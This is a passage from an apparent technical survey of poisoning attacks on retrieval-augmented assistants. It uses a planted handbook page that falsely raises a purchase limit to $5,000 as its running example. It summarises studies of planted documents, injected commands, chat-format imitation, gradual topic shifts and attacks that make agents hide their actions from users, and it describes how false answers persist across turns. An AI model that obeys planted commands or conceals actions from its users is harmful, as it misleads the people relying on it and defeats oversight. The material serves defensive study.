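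When they also raised the strength of the evidence in the context from 1 to 8 on their scale, the share of Llama's answers that matched its memory fell from 33.7% to 17.1% without any intervention. An attacker who can plant several pages may therefore benefit from stronger evidence as well as from filling more places in the prompt.

### How planted documents exploit the trust

Several recent attacks deliberately mention the true answer, even though this could remind the model of what it learned in training. Each attack plants one document per question and gives the model a reason to discount the true answer.

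The CorruptRAG attack plants a text that presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as the latest information. This makes the genuine passages in the prompt much less persuasive, because the planted text includes a reason for the disagreement. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the attack's two variants on three datasets and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. The attack success rate was between 84% and 98%, compared with 52% to 83% for a single text from black-box PoisonedRAG, which only asserts the false answer. The researchers also tried a language-model detector, which caught 95% of planted commands but only 10% of CorruptRAG texts.

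The poisoned text in *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) names the true answer, denies it and explains why people supposedly got it wrong. Both the denial and the naming of the true answer helped the attacker. On Natural Questions, the average attack success rate over four models was 79.0% with the full text, 70.8% when the denial did not name the true answer, and 58.5% with no denial. Over three datasets, removing the denial lowered the success rate by an average of 17.1 percentage points.

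Documents in the ToxicRAG attack describe invented events that overturn the accepted answer, then claim that several authorities agree on the new one. *ToxicRAG* reports attack success rates between 61% and 91% on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The knowledge bases were tiny, with at most 127 genuine passages for the Natural Questions test. It is unclear whether the claimed consensus contributes anything, because changing the number of authorities from 5 to 25 made little difference and the paper did not test a version without them.

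Zhurekbay and colleagues also compared attacks across eight models. The table shows some of their attack success rates on Natural Questions, with one planted document among the top five passages. They used only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack.

| Planted text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim only (PoisonedRAG) | 49% | 55% | 46% | 49% |
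| True answer called outdated (CorruptRAG-AK) | 79% | 82% | 76% | 60% |
| True answer named and denied (DenialRAG) | 84% | 69% | 44% | 60% |
| Command to the model | 86% | 92% | 54% | 34% |

The scoring was as generous as in the original PoisonedRAG study, so the figures may be somewhat high.

The denial lost much of its effect on GPT-5.5, but the claim that the true answer was outdated did not. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can check a flat denial against what it learned in training, but cannot use that knowledge to check whether something has changed since. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the handbook case. A planted page could describe $500 as last year's limit, which would be plausible because companies do raise their limits.

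### How much models differ

RAG Security Bench compared ten models in 2025. A simple injected command succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 65% on Claude, which Zhang and colleagues describe as markedly more resistant than the other models. Claude's advantage was much smaller against false claims. CorruptRAG-AS succeeded 91% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 85% on Claude, and black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 61% and 56% of the time. Models that resisted the attacker's answer did not always give the correct one. Under the simple injection, Claude answered 28% of the questions correctly, compared with 2% for GPT-4o-mini.

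Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, a Gemini model and two open-weight models. To be sure the models knew the facts, they started with a set of advanced exam questions in psychology, economics and health and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then generated realistic documents supporting a plausible wrong answer.

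In a multiple-choice test with plausible documents, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answer most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models. On an older benchmark with openly absurd claims, the models mostly resisted the claims. A planted page with one wrong figure resembles the plausible documents much more than the absurd ones.

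Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. Those responses were much more likely to keep the correct answer. For Gemini and the open-weight models, the conflict came up considerably more often in the reasoning than in the explanation given to the user. Chat interfaces often hide the reasoning, so a user might never learn of the conflict.

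Luo and colleagues then put the documents in realistic writing tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, which leaves the user with a usable draft.

*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026), however, cites studies in which large models relied too heavily on their parametric knowledge and sometimes rejected documents that contradicted it. That tendency would protect a model from a planted page that contradicts a well-known fact, but it would also keep the model from accepting a genuine correction.

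### When trusting the document is reasonable

Pham and Tran formalize when following the context is beneficial. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Giving an answer that has probability q of being correct therefore has an expected score of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive when q is above one half.

An assistant with no knowledge of its own should repeat the document whenever the document is more likely right than wrong. Most company handbooks easily meet that standard. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold rises to 90%, which a well-kept handbook may still meet.

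When the model does have relevant knowledge, the best policy depends on how often the context is right. Call that share π. A method that does not take π into account has an expected score of

S(π) = π S(1) + (1 − π) S(0)

where S(1) is its score when the context is always right and S(0) its score when the context is always wrong. Plotted against π, this is a straight line. With the GRACE figures for Qwen, the lines for following the context and for Astute RAG cross where somewhere between 60% and 73% of contexts are right. Above that point, following the context is better.

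Favouring the model's memory over retrieved text can also do harm. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen by itself was wrong 60% of the time. Pham and Tran's system, which gives weight to the model's knowledge, scored 2.0 on these questions, while simply reading the context scored 11.4.

These calculations treat errors as a property of the whole knowledge base, but a targeted attack can make the context wrong for one question and leave it right for thousands of others. An operator who measured π on a random sample of questions would therefore get a high figure and have good reason to let the assistant trust its documents, including on the question about purchase limits.

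The calculations also assume that wrong contexts look much the same from one system to another, but attackers write theirs to be convincing. Even without an attacker, the component that chooses the final answer in Pham and Tran's system became unreliable when they switched from database facts to ordinary passages. With Llama, it assigned an average probability of 49% to answers that were correct only 18% of the time.

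## Why models follow instructions found in documents

The planted handbook page could mislead the assistant with a false figure alone, but it could also contain a command, such as one to approve every order below $5,000 and not mention the page. The company never meant handbook pages to direct the assistant, but the language model can still follow the command because it receives the operator's rules, the employee's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens. It has only formatting and habits learned in training to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should use only as information.

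### One sequence of tokens

An application puts markers around each part of the prompt to show its role: system prompt, user message, earlier answer, or output from a tool such as a search. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the tool marker as meaning that the model should use the text but never obey it. The marker cannot enforce this because it is also just input, and the model has to learn what it implies.

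The content of a message does not by itself determine whether it is data or an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that is plain data in one context but amounts to a request to share confidential project details in another. A handbook is a difficult case because it consists largely of instructions. The assistant should report the rule about second signatures to staff, not carry it out, and a planted command would have the same form as many of the sentences around it.

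Ye and colleagues tested how models tell the roles apart. They wrapped the same web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to recover the marker from the model's activations. Because only the markers differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. They then put real user messages inside tool markers. In four open-weight models, the classifier gave the user role an average probability of 76–88% and the tool role never more than 20%, which shows that the way the text was written affected the role the classifier detected more than the marker did.

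This confusion also predicted whether an attack would work. The researchers hid one fixed command, to upload a private file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the surrounding text. Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group that the classifier rated least like user text and 70% of the time in the group it rated most like user text.

### Ranking instructions by source

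Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and it has since affected deployed products. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from a user's email and files, so a malicious message can sit in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it to answer a question. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the EchoLeak vulnerability of 2025 showed an injection could make Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. Ye and colleagues cite another demonstration from 2025, in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate a person, steal data and turn on a boiler.

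In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state OpenAI's current version of this instruction hierarchy, which runs from the system message through the developer and the user down to tools. Let B_0 be the set of all possible responses, and C_i the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from the i-th source, starting at the top. Then

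B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if this set is not empty, and B_i = B_(i−1) otherwise.

Each source narrows the choice of responses, unless following it would break a higher-ranked instruction. If the operator requires the assistant to name its sources, a page's instruction not to mention that page has no effect. But when neither the operator nor the user has mentioned sources, there is no conflict, so the rule, taken literally, requires the assistant to follow the page's instruction. Because ranking only settles conflicts between instructions, an operator who wants the assistant to ignore all instructions in documents needs a separate, high-ranked rule that says so.

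*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* uses a slightly different order, ranking the conversation history above tool output and below the user. Under this order, a planted command would move up a rank if the assistant repeated it in an answer, because it would then be part of the history.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy. A second model wrote low-ranking messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break simple higher-ranking rules, such as never to output a certain word, and a program checked whether it had obeyed the rules. After training, GPT-5-Mini resisted 100% of the attacks in OpenAI's internal set of fixed injection attacks, up from 44%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, the share it resisted rose only from 88% to 91%.

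People who could revise their attacks still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks with the trained model, compared with 36.2% with the original. They made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. These tasks resembled the training tasks and did not involve planted documents, so the 11.7% does not apply to a knowledge base. The result does show why a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of safety.

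Models also differ in how they rank their sources. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined eight models whose system prompt and user gave conflicting instructions about harmless matters of format and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and some favoured neither. Within the Gemma-4 family, the system prompt's advantage grew with model size. A company that runs a small open-weight model on its own servers should therefore not assume that the model ranks instructions by source at all.

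### How leading models hold up

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply concealed this from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

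Participants in the competition could read the conversation before writing their text and could retry as often as they liked. Someone who plants a page in a company's document store usually has neither advantage. But the share of successful attempts stayed roughly constant throughout the competition, so even a success rate of 0.5% offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

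Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder reported that in a test by Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack worked in 129 browser scenarios. According to OpenAI figures given by Cross, GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one in 35 indirect attacks got through. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained a model to search for new attacks.

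Most of these results concern agents that can send emails, change files or move money. An assistant that only answers questions may be easier to command. In the comparison by Zhurekbay and colleagues in the previous section, GPT-5.5 still gave the attacker's answer to more than half the questions when a command was planted. A likely reason is that safety training teaches models to refuse actions like forwarding a password, but not requests like stating a wrong purchase limit. The studies used different models and scoring, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

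### Imitated conversations and gradual changes of topic

If models judge the source of a text partly by how it looks, a planted text that resembles a conversation should work better than a bare command. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested this by putting injected text in the format that a model's own software uses to separate speakers. This raised the average attack success rate across six open-weight models from about 5% to 32% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, and from about 15% to 46% on InjecAgent, a similar set.

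A second version used the same format for an invented discussion in which a user and an assistant gradually agree on the harmful step. It succeeded 52.33% of the time on InjecAgent. The formatting mattered more than the persuasion. Across both benchmarks, the invented discussion had an average success rate of 13.8% as plain text and 45.6% with the imitated format.

The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, the imitated format raised the success rate of a simple command from 0% to 57.3% with GLM-4.5 but only from 16.5% to 17.7% with Grok-2. Chang and colleagues attribute Grok-2's small increase to its format, which marks the speakers less distinctly and so gives an imitation less authority.

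Ye and colleagues found a similar effect with text that imitates a model's private reasoning. When they added such text to harmful requests, models complied 61% of the time. The rate fell to 10% when another model rewrote the same arguments in a different style. This is stronger evidence than the classifier results because the researchers changed the style and kept the argument.

An invented conversation can also make the injected command less abrupt. *TopicAttack* (2025) describes one that begins near the subject of the genuine document and moves towards the attacker's request over several exchanges. The tests used 900 questions, with injected requests for advertising, phishing and propaganda. Without a defence, GPT-4.1 followed the request every time, but an older attack also succeeded 98.33% of the time. When the application repeated the user's question after the retrieved text as a defence,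 the gradual attack succeeded 61.89% of the time, and no other attack exceeded 16.22%.

Only part of that advantage comes from the change of topic. The attack also includes a passage meant to hold the model's attention on the injected request, and in one test with a smaller model, removing this passage lowered the success rate from 72.67% to 46.78%. In successful attacks, models tended to give more attention to the injected request relative to the user's question. This is a correlation, so the attention may reflect the model's choice of which request to follow without causing it.

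These results suggest that a model reading the handbook's page on purchase approvals would be more likely to follow a command about approvals than one about an unrelated subject. Matching the command to the page takes the attacker no extra effort, since the page has to be about purchasing for the retriever to find it.

### Early and late injections

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) varied when an agent encounters an injected command. The agents alternated between reasoning and calling tools, and each of the 20 tasks had a planned sequence of three tool calls, such as searching for a file, reading it and writing a note. Rashidi placed the command in the output of one call at a time. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini.

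| Tool call with the command | Runs that reached it, out of 20 | Runs that followed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The success rate is the product of two probabilities:

ASR(d) = P(the agent reaches call d) × P(it follows the command, given that it reaches call d)

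Most of the drop between the first and second calls comes from the first factor. The agent often finished its task after one call and never saw the command. The fourth and fifth calls were outside the planned sequence, so their zeros are not very informative.

The second factor also declined, from 67% at the first call to 57% at the second and 29% at the third. Rashidi suggests that earlier, harmless results give the agent a clear sense of its task, so a later command seems out of place. But the second and third calls had only seven encounters each, so the decline could be due to chance. Rashidi also notes that tasks needing more calls may differ in other ways.

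Wording appeared to matter, though the samples were again small. At the first call, a plain request succeeded in 25% of runs, one presented as helpful to the user in 55%, one that claimed authority in 60%, and one that assigned the agent a new role in 75%. None of the differences from the authority version was statistically significant. Limiting the agent to three, five or seven turns had almost no effect, with success rates of 60%, 60% and 65% at the first call. (An overview figure in the paper gives 10% for the three-turn limit, but the results table and the text both give 60%.)

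Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed a command at any position. At the first position, it called no tool in nine of the 20 runs and so could not have seen the command. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not act on the command.

A position in this study is a tool call within one task, not a turn in a conversation, so the results apply to the handbook assistant only by analogy. The first factor carries over most easily. A command can influence only answers the model writes after receiving it. A page retrieved for the opening question is present from the start, but one that matches only a later question may never enter the conversation.

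The second factor would imply that the same command is weaker after several harmless turns. *TopicAttack* includes a test closer to this situation, with four clean questions and answers before the poisoned document. When the user's question was repeated as a defence, the clean turns reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4.1 from 61.89% to 34.44%. The rate fell less on two Llama models, from about 80% to 71% and 63%. Without a defence, the clean turns made almost no difference, and GPT-4.1 still followed the injected request 99% of the time. Harmless earlier turns may strengthen other protection, but they did not protect these models by themselves.

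Ye and colleagues also report that the earlier a piece of text came in the prompt, the more the model represented it as part of the system prompt, and that adding system markers to later text did not change this. A page that stays in the history from the first turn might therefore gain some extra authority, because it comes before everything the employee writes afterwards. Ye and colleagues did not test this in conversations with planted documents.

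### What a command adds to a false claim

A false claim affects only the answers it is relevant to. The $5,000 figure affects answers about approvals, but not answers about how to claim travel expenses. A command can set a rule for the whole conversation, such as recommending one supplier whenever a purchase comes up. If the system keeps retrieved passages in the history, the model reads the rule again at every turn. If it keeps only the answers, the rule persists only to the extent that an answer repeats it, unless the assistant has also saved it to memory.

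An attacker can also instruct the assistant to hide what it has done. In one scenario from the competition, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a planted message makes the agent mark an important deadline notice as read and omit it from the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to ask about the missing email.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often this happens by splitting the attack success rate in two:

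ASR = CSR + OSR

The covert success rate (CSR) counts successful attacks that leave no trace in the agent's final reply, and the overt success rate (OSR) counts those that the reply reveals. On LLaMA-3.3-70B, ChatInject succeeded in 32.14% of 949 test cases but stayed hidden in only 2.63%. In most of the other successful cases, the agent told the user what it had done.

Lee and colleagues traced the difference between covert and overt successes to what the agent did last. In 67.7% of covert successes, the agent returned to the user's task after the injected one, so its reply was about the user's task. In 70.9% of overt successes, it stopped after the injected action and reported it. They then designed an attack that sends the agent back to its original task. On the same model, this attack succeeded about as often as ChatInject, at 32.46%, but stayed hidden in 23.81% of cases. An attacker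 can therefore get much of the concealment without asking the agent for secrecy.

These tests covered single requests, and Lee and colleagues point out that a user might notice the attack later in a longer conversation. A question-answering assistant also differs from these agents because the harm is the answer itself, which cannot be hidden from the user. A command can make the model omit the answer's source, but if the application lists the retrieved passages separately, as LlamaIndex's chat component allows, the employee can still find the planted page there.

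## How a false answer carries into later turns

If the assistant answers the employee's first question with the planted $5,000 limit, the false figure is already in the conversation when she asks about the laptops. Researchers have seldom directly tested how such an answer affects later ones. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), a paper on tracing the documents behind false answers, notes that most poisoning attacks occur in single-turn dialogue. Much of the evidence on later turns therefore comes from related experiments, in which models repeated earlier mistakes or researchers inserted false statements and instructions into a conversation.

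### The laptop order, turn by turn

At turn 1, the employee asks for the limit, the retriever returns the planted page, and the assistant answers that purchases up to $5,000 need no second signature.

At turn 2, she asks whether she can order three laptops at $900 each today. Suppose the search returns pages about approved laptop models and delivery times, but none about limits. The assistant works out that the order costs $2,700 and compares it with the only limit in its context, $5,000, so it answers that she can go ahead without a second signature.

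The assistant's only mistake at turn 2 is the false premise. The sum and the comparison are correct, and every page it retrieved is genuine. An operator who checked the passages retrieved for this answer would find nothing planted.

At turn 3, the assistant drafts the order note and might write that the purchase is within the approval limit. That sentence depends on the conclusion from turn 2 and doesn't need the figure. The employee may then send the note to a colleague who hasn't seen the conversation.

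The false limit changes the decision only for some orders. If L is the real limit, L′ the planted one and c the cost, the assistant wrongly waives the second signature when

L < c ≤ L′

which here means orders above $500 and up to $5,000. It gives the right answer for a $300 keyboard and for an $8,000 server. A conversation can therefore contain the false limit for many turns without a wrong decision, and a test that only counted wrong decisions would miss it.

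### Three routes to the next turn

The $5,000 figure can reach turn 2 through the planted page itself, the assistant's earlier answer, or a summary of the conversation, depending on which of these the system keeps between turns.

If the system keeps search results in the history, the model receives the planted page again at turn 2. But the page is still labeled as a search result, perhaps with a file name, so the model or the user can trace the figure to that page.

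If the system keeps only the messages, the $5,000 limit appears in the prompt as something the assistant said. Unless the answer named its source, the model can't distinguish it from an answer based on a genuine page.

A summary can remove the source even when the original answer gave one. For example, "According to a page called 'Purchasing update', the limit is now $5,000" may become "The purchase limit is $5,000". *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), a study of how systems compress conversations into stored notes, attributes such losses to developers optimising for short text that still contains the answer, since hedges, attributions and dates can be cut without removing the answer.

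Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, calls this failure factwashing. In one of his examples, an assistant is told that someone said Alice was promoted, and its memory system records as a fact that she became an administrator. A later step then gives her access she should not have. In a labelled sample, factwashing accounted for 55% of the faulty notes based on conversational hearsay but only 7% of those based on business email. A handbook page is closer to business email because it states its rules without hedging, but a summary of it is likely to leave out the page's name.

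According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summarisation discards specific values and exceptions first, in favour of general statements. A summary written after turn 2 might therefore record that the laptop order needs no second signature but omit the $5,000 limit. The error would then be harder to catch, because an employee who remembers the real limit could recognise $5,000 as wrong but would have no figure to check in the summary.

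The surrounding software also affects whether planted text is mistaken for the user's words. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested nine coding agents. Five of them flattened the conversation into plain text, and planted text could then enter a summary as if the user had written it. This could not happen in the other four, which kept a separate record of each message's role.

### A small model of carry-over

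A simple calculation shows how these routes can add up. Let x_t be the probability that the answer at turn t relies on the false claim, with x_0 = 0. At each turn, the retriever finds the planted page with probability r, and the model accepts its claim with probability g. If the previous answer relied on the claim, the claim survives into the new answer with probability s. The new answer avoids the claim only if the old claim does not survive and the new search does not introduce it again:

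x_t = 1 − (1 − s x_(t−1))(1 − rg)

The following numbers are invented. If r = 0.3 and g = 0.6, each search introduces the claim with probability 0.18. If s = 0.9, the claim carries over from turn 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162, so the probability that it is present at turn 2 is 1 − (1 − 0.162)(1 − 0.18), or about 0.31.

| Turn | Without carry-over (s = 0) | With carry-over (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
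| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

In a longer conversation, the last column levels off at rg / (1 − s(1 − rg)), or about 0.69.

A longer conversation gives the retriever more chances to find the poisoned page, even without carry-over. If each search has a 0.18 probability of introducing the false claim, the probability that at least one of three searches does so is 1 − 0.82³, or 0.45. Without carry-over, a false answer at turn 1 has no effect on turn 3. With perfect survival (s = 1), a claim that enters the conversation never leaves it, so the probability of a false answer at turn 3 is also 0.45.

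The handbook case differs from the table because the planted page matches the opening question much better than later questions. Suppose the retriever always finds the page at turn 1 and never again. With the same g and s, the probabilities of a false answer at turns 1, 2 and 3 are 0.60, 0.54 and 0.49. Without carry-over they would be 0.60, 0 and 0, so carry-over accounts for all of the harm after turn 1.

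The formula rests on several independence assumptions, none of which is quite realistic:

- The chance of retrieving the page does not depend on earlier turns. In many systems it does, because the history helps to form the search query.
- The model accepts the page equally often whatever the history contains. A model that has already answered $5,000 would probably accept the page more readily, and one that has answered $500 less readily.
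- The old claim survives independently of what the new search finds. In reality, a genuine page on purchase limits could displace it.
- Only the previous answer matters, and s is the same at every turn. A full history still contains the answer from turn 1 even if the answer at turn 2 was correct, and survival also depends on whether the new question concerns the limit.

The calculation therefore illustrates how a false answer can carry into later turns, but does not predict how often this happens. Evidence is most needed for s, the chance that a later answer repeats or relies on a false earlier one.

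### How often models build on earlier errors

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of earlier answers in ordinary conversations, without an attacker. Four models answered the users' messages again in 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. The smallest model was Qwen3-4B and the strongest was GPT-5.2. Each model received either the full history or a reduced version, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

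Context pollution is the spread of errors or habits of style from earlier answers to later ones. A judge model flagged it in 104 of 729 answers by GPT-5.2 (14.3%). These answers came from 59 of the 150 conversations in this part of the study, so pollution affected about two in five conversations.

Most cases did not involve false facts. In 39 of them, GPT-5.2 kept using the approach from an earlier answer although the user had asked for something else. In 30, it reused unsuitable code, such as a setting for one data-analysis method in a program for another. Only 27 answers, or 3.7% of the total, repeated or treated as true a false fact from an earlier answer, such as an invented detail about a novel. These 27 are the most similar to the $5,000 limit.

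Both 14.3% and 3.7% are shares of all answers, including those that followed a completely correct history. Neither is an estimate of s, which concerns only answers that follow a false one, so s could be much higher than 3.7%.

To find out whether long prompts alone caused the problem, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length. The problem disappeared in all 96 cases in the three main groups, which makes length an unlikely cause. However, this result partly follows from the test's design, because a model is unlikely to repeat a false fact that is no longer in its prompt.

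One response in this experiment suggests why earlier answers may influence later ones. GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, calling them unrelated garbage text, although the researchers had inserted that text. The earlier answers in the main test were not GPT-5.2's own either, since they came from the original conversations with older models. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may give special weight to text that appears to be their own.

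Replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full history, or better, and so did keeping only the latest exchange. Removing all the assistant's answers but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and removing the whole history lowered it substantially. Shortening the history often did no harm partly because 36.4% of user messages were self-contained requests that the model could answer without any history.

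In a separate test with 103 maths problems, a user revealed the details of each problem bit by bit. Splitting up the problems this way lowered the model's accuracy, and removing its earlier answers from the conversation recovered part of the loss. In some of the failures with the full history, the model had invented a detail early on and kept using it.

Reducing the handbook assistant's history to a one-sentence summary would preserve the false answer, which is only a sentence long. Keeping only the latest exchange would preserve the false answer at turn 2, and at turn 3 would preserve the conclusion that the laptop order is allowed. Removing the assistant's answers would stop the history from carrying the false answer forward. Little would be lost in this case, because the employee's own messages contain the number of laptops and the price, and the assistant could search for the limit again.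 That search might return either the planted page or the genuine one.

### When removing earlier answers helps

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the problem as an inequality. U_t stands for the user's messages up to turn t, and A_(t−1) for the assistant's earlier messages. On average over the conversations it considers,

p(correct | U_t, A_(t−1)) < p(correct | U_t)

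The model is thus less likely to answer correctly when its own earlier messages are in the prompt. This is a weakness of present models, because an ideal reasoner could ignore unhelpful text, and extra messages would never lower its accuracy. This comparison applies best when the user's messages contain everything needed for the task.

Deleting the assistant's earlier messages to keep a false answer from carrying forward fails when those messages contain information that exists nowhere else. In a simulated telecom help desk, an agent ran diagnostic checks whose results appeared only in its own messages. With the full history, three models scored between 68% and 79%. With the assistant's messages removed, all three scored 0%, because the agent kept repeating its checks until it ran out of steps.

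The same paper contains the most direct evidence that a false statement in the assistant's earlier messages can damage a later answer. In artificial conversations about database and coding tasks, the researchers generated the final answer with and without a given passage in the history. Removing a false statement they had inserted raised accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, while removing an inserted passage with no content made no significant difference.

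Another test used 111 passages that the assistant had written naturally. Removing a passage raised accuracy by an average of only 2 points, and a small minority of passages caused most of the harm. Most of an assistant's earlier text is thus harmless, but a single false statement on a central point can do a lot of damage, such as a wrong purchase limit when the next question is about approval.

The proposed remedy, called AC3, is more selective than deletion. Before each answer, a separate model called the analyser reads only the user's messages and writes a specification of what the user wants. It then compares the assistant's earlier work with that specification. The software adds this analysis to the conversation, rewrites the conversation, or replaces it with the specification and the work the analyser judged correct.

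On a full set of 107 database tasks, accuracy was 56.1% with the whole history, 69.2% with the assistant's messages removed, and 75.7% when AC3 replaced the conversation. Using a model that only summarised the history faithfully did not improve accuracy, which ranged from 47.7% to 53.3%. When not instructed to look for errors, that model flagged none in 340 summaries. This supports the concern about summaries, since an accurate summary of a false answer repeats the falsehood.

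The analyser lost most of its benefit when it could read the assistant's messages while working out the user's request. In small single trials, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on maths and from 53% to 11% on code, which was worse than using no analyser. Telling the analyser to rely only on the user's requirements did not close the gap. The paper therefore calls pollution contagious.

AC3 would have trouble with the handbook conversation because it treats the user's messages as the standard of truth. The employee never says what the limit is, so the $5,000 answer contradicts nothing she has written and the analyser has no basis for flagging it. Replacing the conversation might still remove the figure by accident, because this method discards most of the assistant's text, whether true or false. But the analyser might also list $5,000 as correct work and carry it forward.

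### What lasts for ten turns

The experiments above mostly measure how earlier text affects the next answer. Wang (2026) studied longer conversations in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*. The title refers to hidden state, such as a tool registered under a familiar name, that keeps affecting an agent after the step that created it. In one experiment, Wang injected a false fact, preference, instruction or persona at the start of a conversation, continued with unrelated messages, then tested whether the injected content still affected the answers.

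The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with ten runs for each type of content.

| Injected content | Affected runs at injection | Affected runs ten turns later |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, such as always recommending Python | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction | 100% | 100% |
| Persona or sign-off | 90% | 10% |
| False fact, such as Lyon being the capital of France | 0% | 0% |

A longer test of 20 turns, with three other models and five runs per combination, gave less consistent results. Preferences again persisted in every run. The two Qwen models never adopted the instruction, while GPT-4o-mini did not follow it at first but did in all five runs at turn 20. GPT-4o-mini never adopted the false facts, whereas the Qwen models rejected them at first but repeated them in every run at turn 20. Only some models therefore correct false facts, and checking an assistant immediately after an injection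 could miss an effect that appears later.

Wang suggests that a model can reject a false claim about the capital of France because it learned the true answer in training, whereas nothing in its training contradicts a preference for Python. If so, a model should also be less able to reject a false claim about a private purchase limit, although Wang did not test private facts.

The method also limits how far the results apply to poisoned documents, because the injections came through system prompts, tools and response policies rather than pages in a knowledge base. A system prompt has more authority than a retrieved page and normally stays in the prompt for the whole conversation. The experiment is therefore closer to a system that keeps the planted page in the history than to one that keeps only the assistant's answer.

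The samples were also small. Ten affected runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, and five out of five with a rate as low as 57%. Wang also withdrew significance tests from other parts of the study, one because the surviving data could not reproduce it and another because the study's design had determined the difference in advance. Those tests concerned changes in behaviour and the completeness of logs, so their withdrawal does not overturn the persistence results, which Wang reports as counts and rates.

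### Honest history carries over too

If false answers influence later turns, correct ones should as well. The best evidence from poisoned retrieval comes from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), which presents AuthChain, an attack that plants one document per question. The document covers all the people, places and relationships in the question, and supports the false answer with a recent date and an apparent endorsement from an authority.

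In the multi-turn test, a language model wrote three rounds of conversation leading up to each target question. The assistant then answered the question with the planted document in its knowledge base. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-3.5 without and with the earlier conversation. HijackRAG is an older attack that includes a command to give the attacker's chosen answer.

| Question set | AuthChain | PoisonedRAG | HijackRAG |
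|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90% → 61% | 69% → 27% | 57% → 48% |
| MS-MARCO | 74% → 54% | 47% → 16% | 39% → 28% |
| Natural Questions | 74% → 57% | 54% → 24% | 40% → 29% |

The clean conversation reduced the success of every attack. PoisonedRAG's success fell by more than half on each question set, while AuthChain's fell by about a quarter to a third. AuthChain may be less affected by the earlier text because it covers the question more fully and appears to be endorsed.

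The paper's tentative explanation is that the earlier conversation contained evidence for the correct answer. This is plausible because the language model wrote each conversation to lead up to the target question step by step. Real conversations might be less helpful. The test did not include unrelated conversation for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of useful evidence from that of a longer prompt. In the *TopicAttack* experiments described earlier, clean turns gave almost no protection against injected commands unless the application also repeated the user's question.

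In this test, the assistant receives the planted document only after three rounds of clean conversation. In the handbook example, the planted page arrives with the first question, so there is no earlier answer to contradict it. The fall from 90% to 61% therefore doesn't show that later turns will correct an early false answer. If anything, it suggests that the false answer would persist, because a model that gives weight to earlier turns would also give weight to a first answer of $5,000.

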